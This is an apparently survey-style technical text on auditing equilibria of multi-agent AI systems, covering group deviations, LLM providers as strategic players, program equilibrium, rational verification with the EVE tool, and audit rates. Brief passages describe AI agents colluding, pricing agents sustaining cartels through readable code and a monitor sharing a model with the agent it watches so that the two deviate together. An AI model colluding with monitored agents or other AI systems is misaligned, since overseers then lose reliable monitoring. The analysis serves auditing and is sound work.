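In the server example with six agents on A and four on B, everyone waits 6 and no single agent gains by moving. But suppose one company operates the six agents on A and wants to minimise their combined delay, which is 36. If it moves m of them to B, their total becomes (6 − m)² + 6m, which is lowest at m = 3. The three agents left on A then wait 3 each and the three moved to B still wait 6 each, for a total of 27. The profile is therefore stable if the players are agents, but has a deviation gain of 9 if the players are operators.

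The company would soon lose part of the gain, because the independent agents on B would start moving to A, where the delay is only 3. If they and the company keep adjusting whenever they can improve, they can settle with two company agents and three independent agents on A, which gives the company a total of 34. Deviation gains are calculated with everyone else's policy fixed, so they measure the incentive to leave a configuration, not the deviator's eventual outcome.

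The auditor needs to know who controls which agents before deciding whose gains to calculate. This requires account or billing records, because the auditor cannot determine ownership from a log of delays.

### Groups that move together

Agents with different owners may also coordinate, for example by exchanging messages. *Pure Nash Equilibria* (Gottlob, Greco and Scarcello, 2011) studies how hard it is to check whether a profile of fixed actions, one per agent, is a strong equilibrium. In a strong equilibrium, no group of agents can change their actions together so that every member gains.

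The profile with six agents on A passes the strong-equilibrium test. An agent that ends up on B waits 6 and gains nothing, so a group whose members all gain would have to end up entirely on A. But A would then have at least six agents, each waiting 6 or more, so no such group can gain. The company's move does not make the profile fail, because the three agents it sends to B are no better off. An auditor who suspects common ownership, or side payments from winners to losers, therefore has to add up the group's payoffs instead of relying on this test.

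Gottlob and colleagues illustrate strong Nash equilibrium with five friends who each choose between a film and an opera and care about who joins them. In one Nash equilibrium, everyone gets a payoff of 1 and nobody gains by switching alone. If all five switch together, each gets 2, so the equilibrium is not strong.

A configuration can fail the test even if no group will actually deviate. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets −2 if both cooperate and −4 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator −5. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. It is not a strong equilibrium, because both players gain by switching to cooperation together. But each would then gain by defecting again, so cooperation lasts only if something binds them to it. An auditor who finds a profitable group deviation should also find out whether the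 members could keep to it.

If ten agents have two actions each, there are ten possible deviations by a single agent and 1,023 by groups of any size, including single agents. With sixty agents, there are 60 single-agent deviations and about 10¹⁸ in total. Gottlob and colleagues prove that checking whether a given Nash equilibrium is strong is coNP-complete in graph games, even if each agent has only a few actions and at most three neighbours who affect its payoff. In the same games, an auditor can check an ordinary Nash equilibrium in polynomial time.

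The proof starts from a logical formula that lists alternatives, such as "x₁ is true and x₂ is false", and holds if at least one of them does. It is easy to find a setting of the variables that satisfies a formula like this, but deciding whether every setting does is coNP-complete. The formula becomes a game as follows:

1. One player per variable chooses true or false, and one player per alternative reports whether that alternative holds.
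2. The reports feed into a tree of further players. Each reports whether either of the two players below it reported "true", and a player called the challenger sits at the top.
3. Every player except those for the variables can also choose a special action, w. It pays 2 to players in the tree if all their neighbours choose it too, and to an alternative's player if the player above also chooses it and the alternative is false.
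4. In the profile to check, the variables satisfy the formula, all reports are correct and everyone gets 1.

If only one player switches to w, that player gets 0, so the profile is a Nash equilibrium. If some setting of the variables makes every alternative in the formula false, the variable players can adopt that setting while all the others choose w, and everyone gets 2. If no such setting exists, no group can gain. The equilibrium is therefore strong exactly when the formula holds under every setting.

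A successful group in this game must include every player above the variables, because w benefits them only when it spreads through the whole tree. An auditor who tested only pairs and triples of agents would therefore find no successful group. For sixty agents with two actions each, testing every group of up to three takes only 36,050 joint switches, but even if none succeeds, larger groups remain untested.

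Deciding whether a game has any strong equilibrium is harder still. Gottlob and colleagues add variables whose players always get a payoff of 1. These players can never gain, so they never join a deviating group, and their choices stay fixed while the others try to make the formula false. After a further change that removes unwanted equilibria, a strong equilibrium exists exactly when some setting of the added variables keeps the formula true for every setting of the other variables. Deciding whether such a setting exists is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a class of problems that involve deciding whether some choice works against every possible reply. The class contains both NP and coNP and lies inside PSPACE.

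Checking becomes feasible again, in polynomial time, if the network of influence is a tree and the auditor has a payoff table for each agent. The method picks an agent that might gain from deviating, works out which neighbours would have to move with it, and passes that requirement along the tree. Deciding whether a strong equilibrium exists is still NP-complete.

### One model advising many clients

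Agents with different owners may act as one without exchanging messages if they all take instructions from the same language model. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) treats the companies that provide such models as the players.

In one model, a large population of clients plays many copies of the same game at once, with each client in one role, such as buyer or seller. Every client has one provider and follows its instructions. Clients meet at random, and neither they nor their providers know who advises the other side. Each provider's share of the clients in each role is public knowledge. For each role, a provider chooses what fraction of its clients to instruct to take each action. Its payoff is the sum of its clients' expected payoffs.

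If each provider advises clients in only one role, the outcomes that are stable for providers are exactly the Nash equilibria of the original game. New equilibria can appear only when a provider advises clients in more than one role, because its clients then sometimes play each other.

Shaki and colleagues show this with the prisoner's dilemma, using the payoffs above. One provider advises 90% of the clients in each role and another advises the remaining 10%. In the only equilibrium, the large provider tells all its clients to cooperate and the small one tells all its clients to defect. The large provider's clients average 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−5) = −2.3, and the small provider's clients average −0.4.

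Testing individual clients would give the opposite result. If one client of the large provider defected alone, it would average −0.4 (0 against 90% of opponents and −4 against the rest), a gain of 1.9. But if the large provider told all its clients to defect, they would mostly meet each other and average −4. The profile is therefore stable for providers but not for their clients. In the server example, the six-agent profile was stable for the agents but not for their operator, so an auditor cannot infer the result at one level from the result at the other.

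Stability also depends on each provider's share of the clients. With these payoffs, the same instructions are in equilibrium only while the large provider has at least 60% of the clients. Below that, the small provider does better by telling its clients in one role to cooperate and those in the other to defect. Clients who switch providers can therefore make a configuration unstable even if the models don't change.

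The main theorem of Shaki and colleagues concerns providers that interact repeatedly. It covers any combination of average payoffs that the providers could jointly produce and that gives each of them more than the others could hold it down to. For any ε above zero, the theorem guarantees an ε-Nash equilibrium with payoffs as close as desired to that combination, provided that the providers care enough about the future. Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems. Since so many outcomes can be stable, knowing that a configuration is stable reveals little about whether it is good.

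Providers sustain these outcomes by punishing any provider that deviates, so they have to work out which one did. They see how often clients in each role take each action, but not which provider advised them. Shaki and colleagues give the example of a heist with a planner, a burglar and a driver, who each name one of the others to investigators. Three providers each advise 80% of the clients in a different role and 10% of those in each of the other two. The providers have settled on a pattern in which burglars always name the driver. If 1% of burglars name the planner instead, any of the three providers could be responsible.

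The proof solves this by reviewing one provider at a time. At secret, random moments, the provider under review makes a test move, telling all its clients in each role to take some chosen action. The others then look for two kinds of irregularity:

- An excess deviation is a change too large for the provider under review to have caused alone. Suppose that provider advises 10% of burglars and its test move tells them all to name the planner. If 11% do so, someone else must also have deviated. The review clears the provider and moves on to the next. A provider that deviates often will sooner or later coincide with someone else's test and produce such an excess.
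- A frequency deviation means that irregular periods are too common. If the provider under review tests in 1% of periods, a block of 1,000 periods should contain about ten irregular ones. In the detailed construction, more than three times the expected share triggers punishment, so the limit here would be 30. The others then hold the provider's payoff down for a set time.

A provider that deviates during its own review can stay below the limit, but it then gains very little.

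The scheme works because all the providers follow it and know the shares. An outside auditor with the same frequencies could rule out a provider too small to have caused a change. To identify the provider responsible, the auditor would generally need the providers' instruction logs or permission to run similar tests.

Shaki and colleagues present their work as theoretical and make no claim about current deployments. They assume that clients always comply and never change providers, and that providers maximise their clients' total payoff, but they note that developers typically optimise today's models to be useful to each individual user. An auditor would therefore need evidence about the training objective before treating a provider as a strategic player. Even a provider that does not act strategically can change thousands of clients' policies at once by updating its model, and testing clients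 one at a time does not cover such a change.

### Choosing which agents to deploy

A firm that uses an AI agent can replace it with another, add a tool or rewrite its instructions. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, describe this as a game between the stakeholders who deploy the agents. Each stakeholder's action is its choice of agent, and its payoff is what it expects to earn when the chosen agents interact, minus costs.

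In the paper's example, two stakeholders use agents to bargain over a contract. Stakeholder 1 chooses between a strong, expensive model and a cheap one. Stakeholder 2 has the same choice and can also add a tool that looks up market prices, which makes bargaining more efficient but shifts power towards stakeholder 2. Each cell lists stakeholder 1's payoff, then stakeholder 2's.

| Stakeholder 2's choice | Stakeholder 1 picks strong | Stakeholder 1 picks cheap |
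|---|---|---|
| Strong, no tool | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| Cheap, no tool | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| Strong, with tool | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| Cheap, with tool | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

The cheap model is always better for stakeholder 1, and the cheap model with the tool is always better for stakeholder 2. The only Nash equilibrium therefore gives each of them 3.90. If they both switched to strong models and no tool, they would get 3.91 and 4.23. The equilibrium is therefore not a strong Nash equilibrium, although stakeholder 1 would gain only 0.01 from the joint move.

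If the platform bans the tool, both stakeholders still choose cheap models, and their payoffs become 4.62 and 3.85. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but stakeholder 2's payoff falls slightly. An auditor who left the tool out of the list of options would have judged this profile stable, even though stakeholder 2 can gain 0.05 by adding the tool when it is available.

Checking this kind of stability can take less work than checking the agents' own policies, because the auditor compares only the available designs instead of every policy an agent might follow. Madmon and Tennenholtz also build a game from recorded bargaining between language models, in which each side picks one of 13 models. Once the average payoffs for all pairs are available, checking a pair takes 24 comparisons, because each side has 12 other models it could switch to. In the only equilibrium, the side that makes the first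 offer picks Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other side picks Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

This verdict covers only those 13 models. Developers have since released many others, each of which gives both sides a deviation that the table does not contain. The table also treats each model as a single option, although a stakeholder could change its prompt in many ways. An auditor would need to repeat the comparison whenever the available models change, and say which prompts and tools the comparison covered.

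### Agents that read each other's code

In all these games, a player's deviation leaves the others' policies as they were. If agents can read each other's code, those policies may include a response to the change of code itself. Tennenholtz introduced a model of this situation in 2004. Each player submits a program that receives the other programs' source code and then chooses an action. A program equilibrium is a profile of programs in which no player gains by submitting a different one. With two programs p₁ and p₂, player i's payoff is

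uᵢ(p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁))

as *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) writes it. Here p₁(p₂) is the action that the first program chooses after reading the second.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes Tennenholtz's solution to the prisoner's dilemma. Both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. With the payoffs used above, each gets −2. If either player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who deviated gets at most −4, so the programs are in equilibrium.

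An auditor who held the other player's action fixed would reach the wrong verdict. Defecting against a player who simply cooperates appears to gain 2, raising the payoff from −2 to 0. If the auditor instead holds the other player's program fixed, defecting loses at least 2. To see the difference, the auditor needs the programs and must know which agents can read them.

Access to code never removes an equilibrium in fixed actions, because each player can submit a program that ignores the other's code and always takes its equilibrium action, as *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows. But access to code can add many equilibria. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for two-player games played only once. According to *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, the theorem shows that any play can occur in equilibrium if it gives both players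 at least what they could secure for themselves. Two sellers could therefore keep prices high in a single round, without the threat of a later price war.

The copy-checking program is fragile because it requires identical code. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that an agent written in C++ and one written in Python would defect against each other, even if they followed the same rule. A software update that changes one line of code could also end cooperation. The paper uses a theorem about what bounded programs can prove about each other to construct programs that cooperate even when their code differs.

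Programs can also predict each other's behaviour by simulation. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies this approach, which treats two programs the same if they act the same. Two programs can avoid simulating each other forever if each skips the simulation with a small probability ε. This is not enough with three players. The paper explains that if each program simulates each of the other two with probability 1 − ε, every simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, so for small ε the number keeps growing.

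Agents do not need to reveal all their code to make credible commitments. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda for the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, suggests that AI systems might share part of their code or their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The agenda lists an open question: "What are the correct solution concepts to use when modelling interactions between AI?" It adds that subgame-perfect equilibrium may be too narrow if AI systems can credibly signal commitment.

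Suppose a pricing agent's code makes it sell at a loss for a year if a rival cuts prices. Carrying out this threat would hurt the agent's owner, so the strategy profile is not subgame-perfect. But if rivals can read the code and the owner cannot change it, the rivals have good reason to believe the threat and keep prices high. An auditor who required subgame perfection would report that this cartel was unstable, although it could last for years.

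Other solution concepts change what it means to deviate. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) studies players who would predict one another correctly whatever any of them chose. A player considering a different action must assume that the others would have foreseen it and responded. The usual deviation gain does not apply to such players, because it holds the others' policies fixed.

AISI also asks how independence should be defined when safety proposals rely on independent AI models, for example to monitor one another. Separate accounts or owners would not be enough if the monitor and the agent it watches run on the same model. An auditor who tests only whether the monitor would gain by deviating alone could miss a deviation that the two make together.

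## Checking a formal model of the agents

Rational verification lets an auditor prove properties of a system's equilibria from the system's rules and the agents' goals, without knowing the agents' policies. It covers every policy that a formal model of the system allows. The auditor needs no logs or model weights, but has to specify exactly what the agents can do and what each agent's goals are.

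### States, goals and properties

Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis*, use a model of states and actions like Rajasekaran and Vardi's, but without chance events or a final step, so a run of the system is an infinite sequence of states. Each agent has a goal, and its payoff is 1 if the run meets the goal and 0 if not.

Suppose two delivery agents want the same loading bay. In each round, each agent either claims the bay or waits. If exactly one claims it, that agent gets the bay permanently. If both claim it or both wait, the bay stays free and they try again. The model has five states: the start, "clash" (both have just claimed), "idle" (both have just waited), "bay₁" (agent 1 has the bay) and "bay₂" (agent 2 has the bay).

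The auditor writes goals and properties in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds statements about time to ordinary logic. F means "eventually", G means "always", X means "in the next state" and U means "until". For example:

- F bay₁ is true of a run if agent 1 eventually gets the bay.
- G ¬idle is true of a run if there is never a round in which both agents wait.

Agent 1's goal is F bay₁, and agent 2's is F bay₂. The operators can also be combined, as in GF clash, which means that clashes keep happening forever, possibly with other events in between.

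Engineers have long used linear temporal logic (LTL) for model checking, which determines whether a property holds on every run a system could produce. The property G ¬idle ("never idle") fails because the rules allow both agents to wait. Rational verification considers only the runs that equilibria produce, so a property that fails model checking can still hold on those runs.

### Some equilibria or all of them

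E-Nash is the question of whether a property holds in some equilibrium, and A-Nash of whether it holds in all. The answers can differ.

The loading-bay game has an equilibrium in which agent 1 claims the bay in every round while it is free and agent 2 always waits. Agent 1 gets the bay at once. Agent 2 wants it too, but any claim it made would clash with agent 1's. In another equilibrium, both agents claim the bay in every round. They clash forever and neither gets it, but neither can do better by waiting, because the other would then get the bay.

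The property F (bay₁ ∨ bay₂), that an agent eventually gets the bay, therefore holds in some equilibria but not in all, so the answer to E-Nash is "yes" and the answer to A-Nash is "no".

For G ¬idle, both answers are "yes". There is only one bay, so at least one agent never gets it. If both agents ever waited in the same round, that agent could have got the bay by claiming it then, so the profile would not be an equilibrium.

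If a model has no equilibrium, the answer to A-Nash is "yes" for every property, because there is no equilibrium in which the property could fail. Gutierrez and colleagues allow only deterministic policies, under which a game of pennies has no equilibrium. An auditor who modelled two agents playing pennies would get a "yes" both for "the system eventually crashes" and for "the system never crashes". The auditor should therefore first check that an equilibrium exists, which is the Non-emptiness problem. *Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* proposes a stricter test for models without an equilibrium, in which the property must hold whenever the agents come as close to equilibrium as they can. The paper defines this closeness using ε-Nash equilibria.

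### Punishing an agent that deviates

There are infinitely many policies, so an algorithm cannot try them all. Gutierrez and colleagues instead look for runs that no agent has reason to leave. An agent whose goal the run meets already has the highest possible payoff, so only the losers, the agents whose goals it does not meet, could gain by deviating.

A loser stays put if the other agents can punish it. The punishment region of agent j, written Punⱼ, is the set of states from which the others, acting together, can prevent j from ever meeting its goal, whatever j does. Let sₖ be the state of the run in round k and aₖ the agents' actions there. The run can arise in an equilibrium exactly when, for every loser j, every round k and every alternative action a′ⱼ,

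next(sₖ, a′ⱼ with the others' part of aₖ) ∈ Punⱼ

where "next" gives the state that follows.

If the condition fails, some loser can leave its punishment region and then meet its goal, so the run cannot come from an equilibrium. If the condition holds, we can construct an equilibrium in which every agent follows the run and, if one agent deviates, the others switch permanently to punishing it.

To solve E-Nash, the algorithm goes through the possible sets of winners. For each set, it takes these steps:

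1. It computes the punishment region of every agent outside the set.
2. It deletes the states that lie outside any of those regions.
3. It deletes every combination of actions from which one of the losers could leave its region by changing its own action.
4. It searches what remains for a run that meets the winners' goals and has the property.

In the loading-bay game, agent 1's punishment region contains every state except bay₁, because agent 2 can block agent 1 by claiming in every round. When the algorithm searches for equilibria in which only agent 1 wins, it deletes bay₂ and every combination in which agent 1 waits while the bay is free, since agent 2 could then claim the bay and get it. In the remaining runs, agent 1 claims in every round until agent 2 waits. When the algorithm searches for equilibria in which neither agent wins, the only combination left is for both to claim, so the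 only run is one in which they clash forever.

The same search answers A-Nash. The auditor looks for an equilibrium that violates the property, and if there is none, the property holds in all of them. For F (bay₁ ∨ bay₂), the search finds the endless clash and returns policies that produce it. This counterexample is often more useful to an operator than a yes or no, because it shows what could go wrong.

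Punishing a deviator may also prevent the punishers from achieving their own goals. The method allows threats of such punishment, so an auditor who doubts that the agents would carry them out has to look for subgame-perfect equilibria instead.

### From temporal goals to parity games

The remaining difficulty is computing the punishment regions. Whether an agent has met a goal such as "every request eventually gets an answer" depends on the whole run, not just on the current state. Gutierrez and colleagues therefore translate each goal into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that tracks progress toward the goal during the run. They then combine the automata with the original model, so that each state of the new model records the original state and every agent's progress.

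Each automaton labels the states of the new model with whole numbers. A run meets the goal if the smallest number that keeps recurring is even. In the loading-bay game, the original states already record all the relevant progress. For agent 1's goal, bay₁ gets the number 0 and every other state gets 1. If agent 1 obtains the bay, the run stays in bay₁ and the smallest recurring number is 0. Otherwise the smallest recurring number is 1, which is odd, so the agent fails.

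Computing a punishment region now means solving a parity game, a well-studied type of game in which two players move through a graph and win or lose by this rule. One player is agent j and the other represents all the remaining agents. The remaining agents choose their actions first and agent j then replies, so j knows what the others will do, as it would when choosing a best response to fixed policies. Adding 1 to every number swaps even and odd, so the others win exactly when j fails to meet its goal. The states from which they can force a win form j's punishment region.

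No one knows whether parity games can be solved in polynomial time, but existing solvers handle them well in practice. The translation takes most of the time. The whole procedure runs in time polynomial in the number of states in the original model, exponential in the number of agents and doubly exponential in the length of the goals. For example, the doubly exponential function 2^(2ⁿ) is 256 at n = 3, about 4.3 billion at n = 5 and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ at n = 6.

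### Running times in EVE

Gutierrez and colleagues implemented the procedure in a tool called the Equilibrium Verification Environment (EVE). The user describes each agent as a module that controls some true-or-false variables, lists commands that define when and how the agent may change them, and writes the agent's goal as an LTL formula. EVE can determine whether an equilibrium exists, solve the E-Nash and A-Nash problems, and construct the agents' policies.

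One of the benchmarks models servers that hold copies of the same data. Each server either answers clients or gossips, meaning it exchanges updates with the other servers. Each server's goal is to gossip again and again. EVE confirmed that in every equilibrium, at least one server keeps returning to its clients. The table gives running times in seconds on a desktop computer with 8 GB of memory, with a two-hour limit.

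| Servers | States | Transitions | Non-emptiness | E-Nash | A-Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 81 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 32 | 243 | 2.3 | 36 | 26 |
| 6 | 64 | 729 | 17 | 634 | 336 |
| 7 | 128 | 2,187 | 203 | over 7,200 | over 7,200 |
| 8 | 256 | 6,561 | 4,697 | over 7,200 | over 7,200 |

These times date from 2020, and a newer computer would shorten them. But it would not handle many more servers, because going from seven to eight multiplied the time for Non-emptiness by 23. In a second benchmark, processes vote on which of them may update a shared file. That model has fewer states, and with eight processes EVE solved E-Nash in about eight minutes and A-Nash in about twelve.

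EVE was generally faster than two earlier tools, PRALINE and MCMAS, although MCMAS was faster on the smallest models. With five servers, neither earlier tool solved E-Nash within two hours.

The tools also gave different results for a three-agent game with only five states. EVE found an equilibrium, while PRALINE and MCMAS found none. In EVE, a policy can react to the actions the other agents took, but in the other two tools it can react only to the resulting states. If deviations by two different agents lead to the same state, an agent that sees only states cannot tell which of the two to punish. An auditor therefore has to find out what the agents can observe about one another before choosing a tool.

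Gutierrez and colleagues also tested two robots that start in opposite corners of a grid with obstacles, each aiming for the other's corner. They checked the property that the robots never occupy the same square. Whether both robots can arrive safely in an equilibrium depends on the obstacles. They cannot on one 4 × 4 grid, because one robot has nowhere to wait while the other passes, but they can on another where both have room to step aside. The time to solve E-Nash rose sharply whenever a larger grid needed another binary digit for its coordinates, because the property is written as a digit-by-digit comparison of the robots' positions.

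Deployed systems usually involve chance, which EVE's models leave out. Gutierrez and colleagues mention PRISM-games, a tool for games with random events, but note that it had only just begun to support equilibria. Another tool, UPPAAL, uses statistical methods to find approximate equilibria.

### Simpler goals

Since long LTL goals account for much of the cost, an auditor can save a great deal by writing simpler ones. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* studies two alternatives. An agent with an average-payoff goal receives a number in each state and tries to maximise the long-run average per round. This suits agents that minimise delay or cost. The second alternative is a restricted part of LTL called GR(1), whose formulas have the form

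(GF ψ₁ ∧ … ∧ GF ψₘ) → (GF φ₁ ∧ … ∧ GF φₙ)

Each ψ and φ describes a single state and contains no temporal operators. The formula means that if every condition on the left keeps recurring, so does every condition on the right. For example, if both agents keep requesting the server, both keep getting it. The loading-bay goals also fit this form because an agent that gets the bay keeps it, so F bay₁ is equivalent to GF bay₁.

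The table combines the results for E-Nash with the A-Nash results that Hyland (2026) lists in *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems*. 2EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in doubly exponential time.

| Agents' goals | Property | E-Nash | A-Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL | LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Average payoff | LTL | PSPACE-complete | in PSPACE |
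| Average payoff | GR(1) | NP-complete | in coNP |
| GR(1) | LTL | PSPACE-complete | in PSPACE |
| GR(1) | GR(1) | polynomial for a fixed number of agents | polynomial for a fixed number of agents |

If there are only a few agents and the goals and the property are all GR(1) formulas, an auditor can therefore expect the check to be feasible even on a fairly large model. The difficulty depends on the property as well as the goals. If agents maximise average payoffs, replacing an LTL property with a GR(1) property lowers the complexity of E-Nash from PSPACE-complete to NP-complete.

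Checking for deviations by groups of agents need not be harder than checking for deviations by single agents. Hyland also lists results for the core, the set of outcomes from which no group can deviate in a way that benefits all its members regardless of what the other agents do. With LTL goals, deciding whether a property holds in some or all outcomes in the core is again 2EXPTIME-complete.

The work on graph games covers a slightly different case, in which an operator controls one of the agents. The operator fixes that agent's policy, or a set of possible policies, and wants to know whether its objective holds however the other agents respond in equilibrium. In one type of goal, quantitative reachability, an agent tries to reach a target as fast as possible. Its payoff is 1/(1 + n) if it arrives after n steps, so it gets 1/2 after one step and 1/4 after three. For these goals, verifying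 the operator's policy is coNP-complete, whereas checking a single given profile takes polynomial time. If the other agents' responses must be subgame-perfect, verification becomes PSPACE-complete.

For some natural goals, no known algorithm can verify stability in every case. If every agent tries to keep a store of fuel or money from falling below zero, no such algorithm can exist. If agents value payoffs less the later they arrive, as economists routinely assume, verification is at least as hard as a problem that mathematicians have not shown to be decidable.

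### Changing the rules

When a check finds a bad equilibrium, the operator can try to remove it by changing the agents' incentives. In one of Hyland's models, each agent prefers runs that satisfy its LTL goal and, among runs with the same result for that goal, prefers those with a lower average cost. A designer, whom economists call the principal, taxes actions to try to make a property hold in some or all of the resulting equilibria.

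Such a tax can remove the endless clash at the loading bay. Suppose the operator charges 1 for every claim. If two agents clash forever, each pays 1 per round and never gets the bay. An agent that waits instead still doesn't get the bay, but its average cost drops to 0, so the clash is no longer an equilibrium. In every equilibrium that remains, an agent gets the bay. That agent pays for only a limited number of claims, so the tax adds nothing to its long-run average cost.

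Agents with these preferences never give up a goal to save money, however high the tax, but many real agents would. Hyland and four co-authors allow for this trade-off in *Incentive design for rational agents* (2024), where an agent's goal assigns each run a degree of satisfaction instead of a yes or no. They study how to verify that an incentive scheme achieves a social objective and how to find a scheme that does.

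They also show that dynamic schemes, which can depend on the history of the interaction, are more powerful than static ones. For example, suppose a warehouse robot returns to its depot after every trip, and the operator wants it to keep visiting both shelf A and shelf B. A static scheme sets one charge for each trip. If the charge for A is no higher than the charge for B, always going to A costs the robot no more than any other plan. A dynamic scheme can add a charge for visiting the same shelf twice in a row, which a robot that always went to A would pay on every trip after the first and a robot that alternated would avoid.

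The incentives may also come from the agents themselves. Hyland describes a model in which agents can offer one another some of their energy before the game begins. These offers change what each agent stands to gain, so a configuration that is stable without them may become unstable when agents can make them.

A principal often cannot observe everything the agents do. Hyland gives the example of a cleaner whose employer inspects the building only occasionally. A cleaner who wants to avoid effort and can predict the inspections needs to clean only right before each one. One way to prevent this is to make inspections unpredictable.

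### Audits that make honest reporting an equilibrium

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, calculate how often a principal has to inspect. Each agent has a private type and reports a type to the principal, who pays according to the report. The principal announces in advance the probability of auditing each kind of report. An audit always reveals a false report, and the agent then pays a penalty. An agent that falsely reports type k can therefore expect

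pay(k) − pₖ · pen(k)

where pₖ is the probability of an audit and pen(k) the penalty. An honest agent of type i gets pay(i) for certain. Honesty is strictly better when the expected penalty exceeds what the agent gains by lying:

pₖ · pen(k) > pay(k) − pay(i)

For instance, suppose a platform pays agents 1 for a basic job and 2 for a demanding one, and relies on them to report which kind they did. The penalty for falsely reporting a demanding job is 4. Lying earns an extra 1, so the platform has to audit more than a quarter of these reports to make lying unprofitable. If it audits 20%, lying earns an average of 2 − 0.2 × 4 = 1.2, more than the 1 for an honest report. If it audits 30%, lying earns an average of 0.8. With a penalty of 10, any audit rate above 10% would be enough.

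At exactly 25%, an agent with a basic job gains nothing by lying, so it is an equilibrium for everyone to be honest. It is also an equilibrium for all agents with basic jobs to lie. Das and colleagues assume that agents settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the principal. An auditor asks for A-Nash instead of E-Nash out of the same caution.

A small change in the audit rate can greatly change what the principal earns. In an example with these payments, half the jobs are basic and an audit costs 1. Correctly reported jobs are worth 3 or 4 to the principal, and misreported ones are worth nothing. With an audit rate just above 25%, the principal earns almost 1.875 per agent, but at exactly 25% the worst equilibrium gives it 0.25. There is no best audit rate, because any rate above 25% could be slightly lower and still work. Das and colleagues' method therefore computes a rate as close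 to optimal as the principal wants.

A fixed audit budget can also make both honesty and lying stable. Suppose there are 1,000 agents, half with demanding jobs, and the platform can run 130 audits, which it spreads evenly over all reports of demanding jobs. If everyone is honest, there are 500 such reports and the audit rate is 26%, so no agent gains by lying alone. If everyone reports a demanding job, the rate drops to 13%, which raises a liar's expected payoff to 1.48 and makes lying stable. The platform would need more than 250 audits to rule this out.

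A group can also easily upset the honest equilibrium. If 21 agents with basic jobs all claim to have demanding ones, reports of demanding jobs total 521 and the audit rate falls just below 25%, so all 21 gain slightly. A company that operates 21 of the agents could arrange this by itself. Das and colleagues consider only deviations by single agents, in a population so large that no one agent affects the distribution of reports.

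### When the model does not match the agents

A proof about a model may not carry over to agents built on language models, because a prompt such as "get the parcel unloaded" does not determine an LTL formula. Suppose agent 1 is satisfied as soon as either delivery agent gets the bay, so that its goal is F (bay₁ ∨ bay₂). It could then break an endless clash by waiting, so the clash would no longer be an equilibrium. The A-Nash answer for "somebody eventually gets the bay" would change from "no" to "yes", although the rules and the prompt are the same.

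Rational verification requires a model of the environment's rules but not of the agents' policies, so the lack of a manageable finite-state description of language-model agents is less of an obstacle here. The paper on graph games defends the approach by arguing that it may be easier to identify the high-level objectives of a person or a complex robot than to model its behaviour. For example, an auditor could model a marketplace's bidding rules without specifying the agents' bids. The auditor would still need evidence from experiments that the agents pursue the assumed goals well enough to reach an equilibrium.

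Hyland concedes that current technology cannot model the real world well enough to provide the input for such a program. Even if it could, these methods would need so much computation that they would be limited mainly to "small-world domains", in which the possible states and the consequences of each choice are known in advance. Hyland replies that simplified models can still show which considerations matter when designing incentives, and how much computation a richer model would need. This is a reason to use the models to understand incentives, but it gives an auditor no assurance about a particular deployment.

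The second part of Hyland's thesis does not assume that agents are perfectly rational. Each agent weighs the benefit of a better choice against the mental effort of departing from its prior beliefs and habits. In a "free-energy equilibrium", every agent makes this trade-off as well as it can, given what the others do. The concept may describe real agents better, but to apply it, an auditor would have to estimate each agent's goals and habits, and how much effort it takes the agent to depart from those habits.

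## Searching for profitable deviations and bounding them

An auditor who has no faithful formal model may still be able to run the agents, in a simulator or as copies that the operator supplies. If switching one agent to a different policy raises that agent's payoff, the profile is unstable. A search that finds no such policy may have missed one, so proving stability also requires an argument that limits how much the untried policies could raise the payoff.

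Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, an agent earns 0.70, and the best substitute policy found so far earns 0.74. The agent's deviation gain is at least 0.04 and at most 0.30, because no policy can earn more than 1. If the auditor's tolerance is 0.05, the auditor can't yet tell whether the profile passes. A longer search might find a policy that earns 0.76, and the profile would fail. But if the search finds nothing better, the upper bound stays at 0.30 however long it runs, and the auditor has to learn more about the game to lower it.

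### Training an agent to exploit the others

Once the other agents' policies are fixed, they are part of the remaining agent's environment, so that agent faces an ordinary learning problem. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) turned this into a general test for games too large for exact calculation. The test freezes one player, trains a new agent to earn as much as possible against it, and reports what the new agent earns.

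The exploiting agent combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. When the search reaches the opponent's turn, it uses the opponent's frozen policy to predict the reply. Where the search stops, the network estimates how good the position is. In a game with hidden cards, such as poker, the search samples the opponent's cards according to how likely each hand is, given the opponent's policy and its play so far. The network then trains on the results of each search. This method requires access to the opponent's action probabilities in any situation the search reaches, but not to its weights.

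Timbers and colleagues study two-player zero-sum games, in which one player wins whatever the other loses. The players' current payoffs add up to zero, so the sum of the deviation gains is

g₁(π) + g₂(π) = u₁(b₁, π₂) + u₂(π₁, b₂)

where b₁ and b₂ are best responses. In other games the auditor also has to subtract what the agents earn now. Freezing and training still works there, with one training run for each agent whose gain the auditor wants to know. In every case a trained exploiter earns at most as much as a true best response, so apart from sampling error the result is a lower bound.

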